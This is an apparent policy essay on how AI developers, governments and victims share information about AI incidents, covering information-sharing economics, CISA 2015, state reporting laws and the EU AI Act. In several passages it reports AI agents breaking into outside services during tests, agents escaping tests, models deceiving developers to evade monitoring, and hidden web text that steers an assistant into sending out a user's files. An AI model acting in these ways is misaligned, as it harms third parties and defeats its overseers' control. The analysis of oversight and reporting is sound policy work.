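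The organizations that AI agents attack have more in common with counties. During the July episode, OpenAI's models also got into four accounts on four other services, and the company said it would notify the services' owners directly, according to Fortune (2026). Each of these organizations could see only what had happened on its own systems, and a warning from one might have helped the next. A center made up only of developers, like the Frontier Model Forum, would leave them out. (Hugging Face has since agreed to a takeover by NVIDIA, which leads the alliance behind the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, so at least one victim may have a say in how that body works.)

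Failures of ordinary AI products are even closer to the election model. If a hospital's AI scheduling system pushes urgent patients down the list, other hospitals with the same system can check their own lists that day and go back to scheduling by hand, without the developer's permission. The nurse who spotted the mistake also has no commercial reason to hide it. The health sector's existing center could send out such a warning.

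A voluntary center is a weak remedy for incidents inside AI developers. It could match victims' reports with developers' records, find the right person to call, and pass one company's lesson to the others. In the 2026 cases, that might have saved between a few days and a few months, but it would not have made OpenAI's on-call staff stop the test on June 27.

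## What would make competing AI companies share?

A developer that reports a flaw in its own model helps its competitors and may lose customers to them. Election offices don't compete, so they never had this problem. Economists studied it in the early 2000s, when the first information-sharing centers were new. Applied to AI, their work suggests that a few rules could get companies to exchange routine warnings, but companies would still have strong reasons to hide their worst incidents.

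### Free riding

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two companies that each protect one set of data, such as customer records. Each pays for its own security and also bears the expected cost of a break-in, which is the probability of a break-in multiplied by the loss. If the companies share what they learn, each also benefits from part of the other's spending. Company 1's total cost is then:

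P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts companies 1 and 2 spend on security, θ₂ is the fraction of its knowledge that company 2 shares, L₁ is company 1's loss from a break-in, and P is the probability of a break-in. P falls when company 1 spends more or company 2 shares more.

If both companies had to share security information, each would spend less on security, because the other's work would replace some of its own. Security might improve or get worse, depending on how well that work replaces their own. But any given level of security would cost less, so both companies would be better off.

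Company 1's own sharing, θ₁, does not appear in its costs, so sharing helps only company 2. It may even hurt company 1, since a better-informed company 2 can cut its own security spending and will then have less information to share. Each company therefore does best by taking what the other offers and sharing nothing, and both underinvest in security. Gordon and colleagues complained that the federal campaign for information-sharing centers had ignored research on this problem.

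To keep the model simple, they also assumed that neither company profits when the other is hacked, and noted that a company that did profit would have another reason to keep quiet. AI developers are often in that position, because a business that built its customer service on one company's model can often switch to another's. A developer that warns a competitor may therefore prevent an incident that would have brought it new customers.

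### The cost of exposure

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) added customers and prices. In its model, two companies decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a company because reports can leak, and the paper gives two cases from 2003. A security firm, NGSS, broke off relations with CERT, which collected reports of software flaws, after accusing it of passing NGSS's findings to potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

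Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries and to bigger companies. When companies share, customers trust the whole industry's products more and buy more of them. Sharing also softens price competition. When one company shares more, its competitor has reason to do the same.

This seems encouraging for AI, where a few large companies sell similar products, but the result depends on customers noticing that the products have become safer. The paper's example is security software, whose buyers include large corporations that pay attention to product safety. A bank choosing an AI model might also notice, but a teenager choosing a chatbot probably would not. Softer price competition also helps the companies but harms their customers, which is one reason antitrust lawyers worry when competitors meet.

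### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B each find one flaw a month that affects both companies' models. (All figures are invented.) A report saves the company that receives it $3 million. Sending one costs $200,000 in staff time and carries a 2 percent chance of a leak that would cost the sender $40 million in lost business, an expected loss of $800,000. Each report therefore costs its sender $1 million on average.

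| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | Both gain $2 million | A loses $1 million, B gains $3 million |
| **A withholds** | A gains $3 million, B loses $1 million | Neither gains anything |

A is $1 million better off if it withholds its report, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so neither shares, and each gives up $2 million a month.

Companies would profit from sharing, even without any rules, if a report brought its sender more than $1 million in return. That could happen with reports of misuse. If company A tells company B about a fraud ring, B might search its records and find ten more of the ring's accounts for A to look up. A report about A's own mistake is much less likely to bring back anything useful.

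### When the companies deal with each other again

But if B can respond to A's silence by never sharing again, withholding saves A $1 million once and costs it $2 million in every later month. Sharing is then the better choice for A as long as the arrangement has more than a one-in-three chance of lasting from each month to the next. The members of the Frontier Model Forum expect to deal with each other for years, so they should easily meet this condition.

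B can punish A for withholding a report only if B finds out, but B doesn't have to find out often. If the arrangement has a 90 percent chance of surviving each month, sharing is A's best choice as long as B catches at least about 6 percent of the reports A withholds.

It is harder to get companies to share serious incidents. Suppose one of A's agents breaks into a hospital's network, and telling B about it would cost A $25 million in expected lawsuits and lost customers. At the same 90 percent, all of B's future cooperation is worth $18 million to A. A would keep quiet even if it knew that B would find out and stop sharing for good. Repeated dealings can therefore keep companies sharing small warnings for years without ever getting them to report the incidents that other companies most need to know about.

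### Anonymous reports and required ones

A center could remove A's name from its reports. If that cut the expected cost of a leak from $800,000 to $100,000, each report would cost A $300,000 to send. A would still save money by withholding reports, so anonymity would reduce the incentive to free ride but not remove it. If anonymity also cut the cost of reporting the hospital break-in by seven-eighths, to about $3 million, A would report it.

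But anonymity is hard to provide when there are so few developers. Removing the name hides nothing in a center with two members. With six, each recipient knows the report came from one of the other five, and the details of the incident would often reveal which one. A town that reported a strange email to MS-ISAC was much harder to identify because the center had thousands of members. Anonymity can also protect free riders, unless the center's staff know who sent each report and count how many each company sends.

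Another approach is to send warnings only to members that contribute. Company A would then lose $3 million worth of reports if it withheld its own to save $1 million, so it would contribute as long as Company B did too. But Company A could meet its quota by reporting routine flaws and still say nothing about the hospital.

Only a duty to report that particular kind of incident, backed by a large penalty, would close this gap. If A had a 10 percent chance of being caught not reporting, a $20 million fine would be enough to make it file a report that costs $1 million. For the hospital break-in, the fine would have to be more than $250 million.

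### Rivals who already share

Banks compete for customers, but they have shared information about threats through FS-ISAC, the financial industry's information-sharing center, since 1999. They do so because they constantly send each other money, and a thief who gets into one bank can use it to steal from another. FS-ISAC also keeps reports confidential, which makes it less risky for a bank to disclose an attack.

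Sharing among banks did not always help anyone else. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that when the ILOVEYOU virus spread in May 2000, a financial industry group knew about it hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus reached an estimated 10 percent of the world's internet-connected devices. CNAS presents the group's failure to alert the agencies as an example of companies' fear of legal trouble. The group was probably FS-ISAC, which was only seven months old, so it may also have had no routine for calling the government. The Frontier Model Forum could similarly share warnings among its members without alerting their customers.

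The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer match for AI because its members compete directly in cybersecurity. The alliance requires every member to contribute a minimum amount of threat information to prevent free riding. It removes details about victims but tells members which company sent each contribution, so a company gets credit for what it shares.

Most of what the alliance's members share is about criminals and their malware, which a security company loses little by disclosing. The alliance is therefore good evidence that competitors will exchange misuse reports under a quota, but poor evidence that they would report their own failures.

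AI companies have shown a similar pattern. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign. Anthropic's own monitoring caught the group, so the disclosure also advertised the monitoring. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, nine days after OpenAI announced something worse. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that exposure hurts a company less when its competitor is sharing too. The timing fits that assumption, although Anthropic had found the break-ins only the week before it disclosed them.

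Automated Indicator Sharing, a free federal program, suggests that goodwill may not be enough to make companies share. It lets companies and agencies exchange threat indicators between their computers, and companies contribute voluntarily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), most of what the program distributes comes from government agencies. Free riding would produce this pattern, though CNAS also mentions flaws in the program's design.

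### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce the legal risks of sharing. Before then, a company that told others about a weakness in its systems could face a shareholder lawsuit, an antitrust investigation or the loss of trade secrets.

The law protects companies that share a "cyber threat indicator", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system. Examples include hostile scanning, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused. The threat must involve an unauthorized effort to harm a computer system or the information on it. Congress excluded anything the First Amendment protects, along with acts that only violate a consumer product's terms of service.

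The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing. Competitors can exchange threat indicators and help each other respond to threats without violating antitrust law, but they still may not use the exchange to fix prices or to trade customer lists or plans for future competition. Information that a company gives the government is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators can't use it against the company. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that companies can share without giving up legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice.

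In return, companies have to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Critics worried about privacy in 2015, but according to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have found no illegal sharing of personal information.

These protections apply to the warning but not to the harm it describes. If A's agent broke into the hospital, the hospital could not sue A for telling B about it, but it could still sue A for the break-in. The law would therefore remove only part of the $25 million that kept A from warning B.

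### Which AI reports the law covers

Neither the law nor DHS's latest guidance on it (November 2025) mentions AI, so the table below is a best guess based on the law's definitions.

| Report | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers use a model to break into companies | Yes | They are attacking computer systems |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an AI assistant into sending out a user's files | Yes | It is a method of getting past a security control |
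| A developer's agent breaks into an outside website during a test | Mostly | The method of entry counts, but the reasons the developer failed to stop the agent may not |
| A phrasing gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon | Doubtful | The safeguard protects people rather than a computer system |
| A competitor copies a model by asking it millions of questions | Doubtful | The competitor may only have broken the terms of service |
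| A fake recording shows a candidate taking a bribe | Probably not | It attacks no computer system, and the First Amendment may protect it |
| A hospital's AI scheduling system ranks patients wrongly | No | Nobody attacked anything |

CNAS wants Congress to explicitly cover distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Developers could then exchange signs of it, such as unusual patterns of questions or groups of accounts working together. They should need little encouragement, since sharing these signs protects their revenue. But a shared list of suspected copiers could also be used to shut out a legitimate competitor, so an antitrust exemption for this kind of sharing needs careful limits.

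Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the law's current definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that the law should "absolutely" be updated for threats such as distillation. A developer's lawyer would probably hesitate to rely on that argument when the company could share nothing instead.

Federal auditors have heard the same concern. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. They also thought uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

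### Two lapses and another deadline

The law's original ten-year term expired at the end of September 2025, and its protections lapsed until November 12, when Congress extended it through January 30, 2026. After a second lapse from January 31 to February 3, Congress renewed it through September. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that another short-term bill would move the deadline to December 11, 2026.

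Companies can still share information while CISA 2015 is lapsed, but the law does not protect what they share during a lapse. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that the lapses and short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law.

It's not clear how much harm the lapses have done. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that expiration would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90 percent. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel said he had not seen "too much change". One lapse lasted six weeks and the other three days, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law, so the lapses are a poor test of what a permanent end would do.

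Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. That matters more for AI than for banking, because banks already have contracts, contacts and 27 years of practice, while an AI center would be asking companies to start sharing under a law that might expire within months.

Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to renew the law for ten years as part of the annual defense bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the bill includes the renewal but the Senate version doesn't. The two chambers had not resolved the difference by late November. In early December, Congress was still working on the bill, and the law was days from lapsing for a third time.

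### Rand Paul's condition

The main obstacle to a long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He won't support one without an amendment to stop federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He gave Roll Call the example of the FBI going to Twitter's headquarters and said, "That would become illegal." He is angry partly because CISA helped flag posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, and the dispute over that flagging also damaged the election center.

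Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has two bills that would extend the law through fiscal year 2035. One would also protect companies retroactively for what they shared during the 2025 lapse. Peters accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency, which has the same initials. The Trump administration agrees with Paul about the agency's past work on false information, but it wants a renewal without conditions. In Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the White House was "pushing for a long-term reauthorization."

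Peters is right that the law had little to do with the posts. A tweet about stolen mailboxes is not a threat to a computer system, and the law already excludes protected speech. Paul is probably using the renewal because other senators badly want it. He can fairly reply that if federal officials have really stopped pressuring companies, a ban would not hinder them.

That depends on how the amendment defines pressure. Google and Meta run social media platforms and also develop AI models. Under a broad ban, an official's lawyers might worry about a call asking Google to investigate a foreign group that was using its AI model to write fake news. A narrow ban on threats would be much easier to work under, and the government accepted similar terms when it settled the Missouri lawsuit in March 2026.

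The dispute therefore affects AI companies that had no part in it. A developer deciding whether to report a hacking group cannot be sure the law will still protect the company next month, partly because of how officials handled complaints about tweets in 2020.

### A council without legal protection

Companies have also lost some protection when they talk to the government in person. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) used to let executives discuss threats with federal officials and each other. DHS dismantled it in 2025 and took 15 months to set up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

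The charter of DHS's new council leaves out the liability protections that companies valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Under the council's predecessor, CIPAC, executives could discuss incidents together without worrying about antitrust claims or regulators. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government needed to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

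The 2015 law fills part of this gap, since companies can still share threat indicators under it. But many useful conversations are less precise. If an executive tells a meeting that the company's AI agents have been behaving oddly and nobody at the company knows why, that information may not qualify as a threat indicator.

### The antitrust suit

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not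 need to wait for one.

The suit is about slowing development, which is different from warning a competitor about a flaw. Customers generally benefit when a flaw gets fixed, but they can lose out if companies agree to release fewer products or release them later. A conversation about a flaw can easily turn into one about slowing down. Suppose company A warns company B that a new kind of agent keeps escaping from tests, and both then delay their agents by three months. They have a good defense if each decided this alone, but if they agreed on it, the 2015 law would probably not protect them, because it does not allow competitors to coordinate their future plans.

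Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough to let companies exchange reports of flaws and misuse. It would do less for agreements on when to release a model, which raise much stronger antitrust concerns.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

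The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

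The investigation could make companies either more or less willing to share. An engineer who writes a frank account of an incident for competitors must now expect that the FTC may read it, so the company's lawyers will want to edit it first. But staying quiet protects a company less if investigators can demand its internal records anyway, and the 2015 law does not shield a company's own logs from them.

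Companies may respond by writing less down, which would be worse than not sharing. OpenAI's staff missed early warnings in 2026 partly because one team did not explain to others what it had seen. A company that discouraged written accounts of near misses would make that mistake more often.

### Would protection shield negligence?

Companies that want more legal protection have a good argument. If the law punishes companies for reporting incidents, they have a reason to hide them, and other developers never get a warning that could prompt them to check their own agents. The White House's AI task force discussed this problem in November, but according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), it discussed possible approaches, not new legal protections.

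Legal protection for companies that report break-ins could let careless ones escape the consequences. Suppose that $5 million a year of extra monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million break-in from 12 percent to 2 percent. The monitoring would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that had to pay for the harm would buy it. If reporting a break-in wiped out that liability, the developer could save $5 million a year by skipping the monitoring, and the victims would bear the extra $10 million of expected harm.

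The 2015 law mostly avoids this problem because the victim can still sue over the break-in. Congress could protect reports about AI models in the same narrow way without excusing carelessness. It could also stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, as long as they could still get the underlying records. That would make some lawsuits harder, because a developer's own explanation of what went wrong is often the best evidence of negligence, but the victim might never have learned of the incident without the report. Protecting developers from paying for the harm itself would be much harder to justify.

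Narrow protection would work only some of the time. In the earlier example, A kept quiet about the hospital because reporting would cost it $25 million and B's future cooperation was worth only $18 million. If $10 million of that cost came from the use of A's report in court, protecting the report would bring the cost down to $15 million, and A would share. If only $5 million came from that use, the cost would still be $20 million, and A would still keep quiet. For incidents like that, somebody would need the power to make A report.

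## Who has authority over an AI incident?

In the United States, nobody has overall authority over AI incidents. California requires developers of the largest models to report the worst incidents, New York and Illinois will do the same from January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. All these reports go to governments, and none of the rules require anyone to warn other developers or the organizations a model has harmed. By contrast, the election center could warn thousands of offices, though it could not order any of them to act.

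### Elections belong mostly to the states

The Constitution lets state legislatures set the "Times, Places and Manner" of congressional elections, though Congress can override them. States also decide how to choose presidential electors, and they run their own elections for offices such as governor and sheriff. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state or local officials to carry out a federal program.

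Congress does have some power over congressional elections, and in 2002 it required states to keep computerized voter lists. Counties use the same lists for every race, so Congress could probably have required them to fix known security flaws too, but it never gave federal officials the power to order those fixes. Federal officials therefore lacked authority partly because of the Constitution and partly because Congress chose not to grant it. The states' reaction to the 2017 designation of election systems as critical infrastructure suggests they would have fought anything stronger.

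The voluntary approach brought in all 50 states, including some that might have resisted an order. But most local offices stayed out, and nobody could require them to join. If a county left a known flaw on its server, the center could only call again. When Arizona's secretary of state delayed telling CISA about the 2025 hack, no federal official could make him report it sooner.

Congress has much clearer power over AI companies than over elections, because the companies sell a product across state lines. But so far it has left AI incident reporting mostly to the states.

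### What three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this leads to injury or death.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing injury or death.
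- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded control.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke deception don't count.

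New York and Illinois copied these triggers almost word for word. The table shows the differences among SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the final text of the RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
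| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Officials may pass it to | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies | Same as California |
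| Yearly anonymized summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | From January 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The triggers for mandatory reporting are narrow. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 probably did not require a report about them unless an agent had deceived its developer seriously enough to meet the fourth test. The threshold of 10^26 operations is another gap, because training has become so much more efficient that a very capable model can now fall below it. The California and Illinois laws encourage developers to report incidents with smaller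 models but don't require it. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

The fines are also small. In the earlier example, company A expected to lose $25 million if it disclosed its agent's break-in at a hospital. Even if California were certain to catch A hiding an incident, a $1 million fine would not change that calculation. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face the fine at all. (A developer caught hiding a death would have bigger worries than the fine, so the laws may still have some effect.)

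Employees who report dangers may be a better safeguard. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing safety staff for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. New York's act has no such provision.

### Who else hears about a report

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. That makes it safer for a developer to be frank, but a competitor or a hospital can't use those requests to see a report. The anonymized summaries might help researchers count incidents, but they come out once a year, far too late to warn anyone.

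New York and Illinois also require each large developer to name three people whom officials can contact. But these contacts only help officials reach developers, and the states must leave their details out of the lists of developers they publish. A hospital under attack from an AI agent could not use them to find the right person to call.

California has the beginnings of a better route. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where developers file SB 53 reports, also offers the state's public bodies free membership in MS-ISAC. The office that receives the reports therefore already pays to connect local governments to a warning network. However, MS-ISAC belongs to a nonprofit, and SB 53 lists only government bodies as permitted recipients of a report. The office could perhaps write a general warning itself, but the law doesn't require it to.

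New York may eventually go further. Its law allows the new office to consider additional requirements, including "sharing plans and protocols". The wording is vague, but the office could use it to require developers to plan how they would warn others.

### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act creates two separate reporting duties, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. One covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The other covers high-risk AI systems, such as certain software used in hiring, education or policing.

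Developers of the general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act says only that they must do so "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets these deadlines for an initial report:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
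| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It also agrees to search news stories, police reports and social media for incidents it may have missed.

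The Code is much broader than the state laws, since a serious cyberattack can require a report even if nobody gets hurt. It would probably have covered at least some of the 2026 break-ins. But OpenAI apparently took four months to learn of its agents' role in the RubyGems case, and a five-day deadline can't speed up that discovery. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* also notes that the Code's reporting criteria are unclear, so developers keep some of the discretion they have in a voluntary center.

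The Commission published a reporting form for these incidents in November 2025. It has tried to reassure developers that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office's full enforcement role began on August 2, 2026. ComplexDiscovery had reported that this date was still on track after the EU postponed other parts of the Act.

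The start date for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems is less clear. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, also from August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products (Orrick, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it may formally apply already. But the delayed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and it is hard to see who would have to report before those rules apply.

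The amendments also simplified who receives some reports. If a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office alone supervises that product and receives its incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Under the Code, a developer's report must include any actions the developer recommends to the authorities. A developer could therefore suggest warning its competitors or their customers, but the Code doesn't require the AI Office to follow the suggestion.

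### One incident, five offices

Suppose that in 2027 company A sells an AI agent in the United States and Europe. The model is above both computing thresholds, and A has signed the EU's Code. While working for a customer, the agent hacks into a company that runs appointment software for hospitals and takes the software offline for a day. Hospitals in Chicago and Lyon lose their schedules.

| Date | What happens | Who must receive a report | Where the warning stops |
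|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The agent breaks in | Nobody, because A doesn't know | The hospitals see only an outage |
| March 4 | A finds the break-in in its logs | Nobody yet | A need not tell the software company, the hospitals or other developers |
| March 9 | The EU's five-day deadline for a cyberattack | The AI Office and possibly French authorities | The AI Office need not warn anyone else |
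| March 12 | A reads that a patient in Chicago died because the outage delayed treatment | Nobody yet | The hospital may still not know that an AI agent was involved |
| March 15 | The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois | New York's new office, and Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Officials may tell other parts of government |
| March 22 | The EU's ten-day deadline for a death | The AI Office, if A has not already reported the death | Same as on March 9 |
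| March 27 | California's 15-day deadline | The Office of Emergency Services | Officials may tell other parts of government |
| January 1, 2028 | Yearly summaries in California and New York | State lawmakers and governors | Other developers might see an anonymized account, ten months late |

A reports nothing to the states at first because, as far as it knows, nobody has been hurt. If the agent had also deceived A's monitoring system in a sufficiently dangerous way, A would have had to report to New York and Illinois by March 7 and to California by March 19. None of the three laws defines losing control, so even after the death, A's lawyers could argue that A never lost control of an agent that was doing a customer's work.

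By March 27, at least five government offices know what happened, including one in New York. Nobody was harmed there, but New York's law covers any model that operates in the state, wherever it does damage. A hospital in Denver that uses the same appointment software may know nothing about the incident, and another developer may be selling an agent with the same tendency.

Other rules might help a little. Data breach laws can require the software company that was broken into to tell people whose information it lost, but that company may not know whose agent did it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has demanded immediate disclosure, so A would probably call Washington on March 4. The Force would be the sixth office on the list, again with no stated duty to warn anyone else.

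A could voluntarily warn everyone on March 4, but the three state laws would not protect it from any resulting lawsuits.

### Federal attempts to override the states

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order seeking a single national policy on AI in place of separate state laws. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the order as a possible basis for federal opposition to the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the act eight days later. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down.

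According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department has already joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Because that law deals with bias, a ruling against it would not necessarily affect a duty to report incidents. In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill released around the start of June 2026 would create federal rules and temporarily override some state AI laws. By early December, Congress had not overridden any of the three reporting laws.

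Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the administration's complaint about a "fragmented patchwork of state laws". The complaint is weaker for incident reporting than for other kinds of AI law, because the states' triggers are nearly identical and a developer that writes one report within 72 hours can send it to all three states. Fifty different definitions would be a burden, especially during an emergency, but so far the states have been copying each other.

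Congress could also cancel the state laws without adding its own reporting duty. No American law written for AI incidents would then require a developer to report the death in Chicago. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which led to Gold Eagle, wouldn't fill the gap, because it relies on voluntary cooperation and says it creates no licensing requirement. When Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed SB 315, he blamed Washington for the states' involvement, saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Springfield Business Journal.

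The state laws already allow for a compromise, since each lets state officials accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if the federal one is at least as strict. A federal guidance document can qualify, even without a statute. The process that Emil Michael is designing for the White House task force might therefore replace the state reports if it matched their deadlines and triggers. New York would still want a copy of each report. Illinois would be harder to satisfy because it also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York do not require this.

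### Should AI be critical infrastructure?

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different way to put a federal agency in charge. It wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, with CISA leading on cyber threats. Derek Johnson (2026) reports in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the new sector would include frontier models and their weights, the companies behind them, data centers and chips.

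Besides priority for help, a designation would give AI companies federal services, often for free. These include incident response, security software, help keeping systems running during an attack, and threat intelligence tailored to the sector.

In their proposal, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that so many industries now depend on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors. Maksimov favors CISA because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross between them. The choice is reasonable in principle, but CISA has lost staff and has had little visible role in the White House task force.

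Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the government to cover at least frontier models eventually, perhaps within the existing technology sector, but he predicted that agencies would fight over who leads. The Treasury already hosts Gold Eagle, and the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing office, would also have a claim. Hayden also pointed out that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status, and adding more industries makes a priority list less useful.

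A more basic problem is that the designation mainly protects AI companies from attackers, whereas in the Chicago example the company's own product did the damage. The election designation came with no power to give orders, and an AI designation on the same terms would not require A to report anything or to warn the hospitals. The largest developers also need free security software less than a county clerk did. A designation could still be worthwhile for the contacts and threat intelligence, but it would not settle who has authority over an incident.

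### Incidents that cross borders

An AI agent in California can break into a computer in Australia as easily as it can break into a computer in Nevada. None of the three state laws requires a developer to report an incident to a foreign government. California and Illinois officials may pass a report to the federal government, which could then alert another country. New York's law allows sharing with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator, although lawmakers probably had American agencies in mind. The European Union has one office for its 27 countries.

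Shared definitions would make this easier. The Commission says it wants its reporting rules to match the incident framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development where possible. Governments that define a "serious incident" the same way can compare reports, but only if someone shares them.

The United States has proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Axios reported the same month that, after a summit with China, the US had announced a channel for AI incidents.

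Such a channel could be most useful for preventing mistaken retaliation. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and shuts down part of a Chinese power grid. Officials in Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and an early call explaining what happened could stop them from striking back. The caller would have to reveal something about what American models can do, so each government would probably save the channel for emergencies. It would be little help with the outage in Lyon or with a flaw that both countries' developers share.

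### Models that nobody can recall

The reporting laws depend on a developer being able to find out what its model has done. Developers of open-weight models often can't, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer. The developer may therefore never learn of an incident, and the reporting deadline may never start. It also can't repair copies that others have already downloaded.

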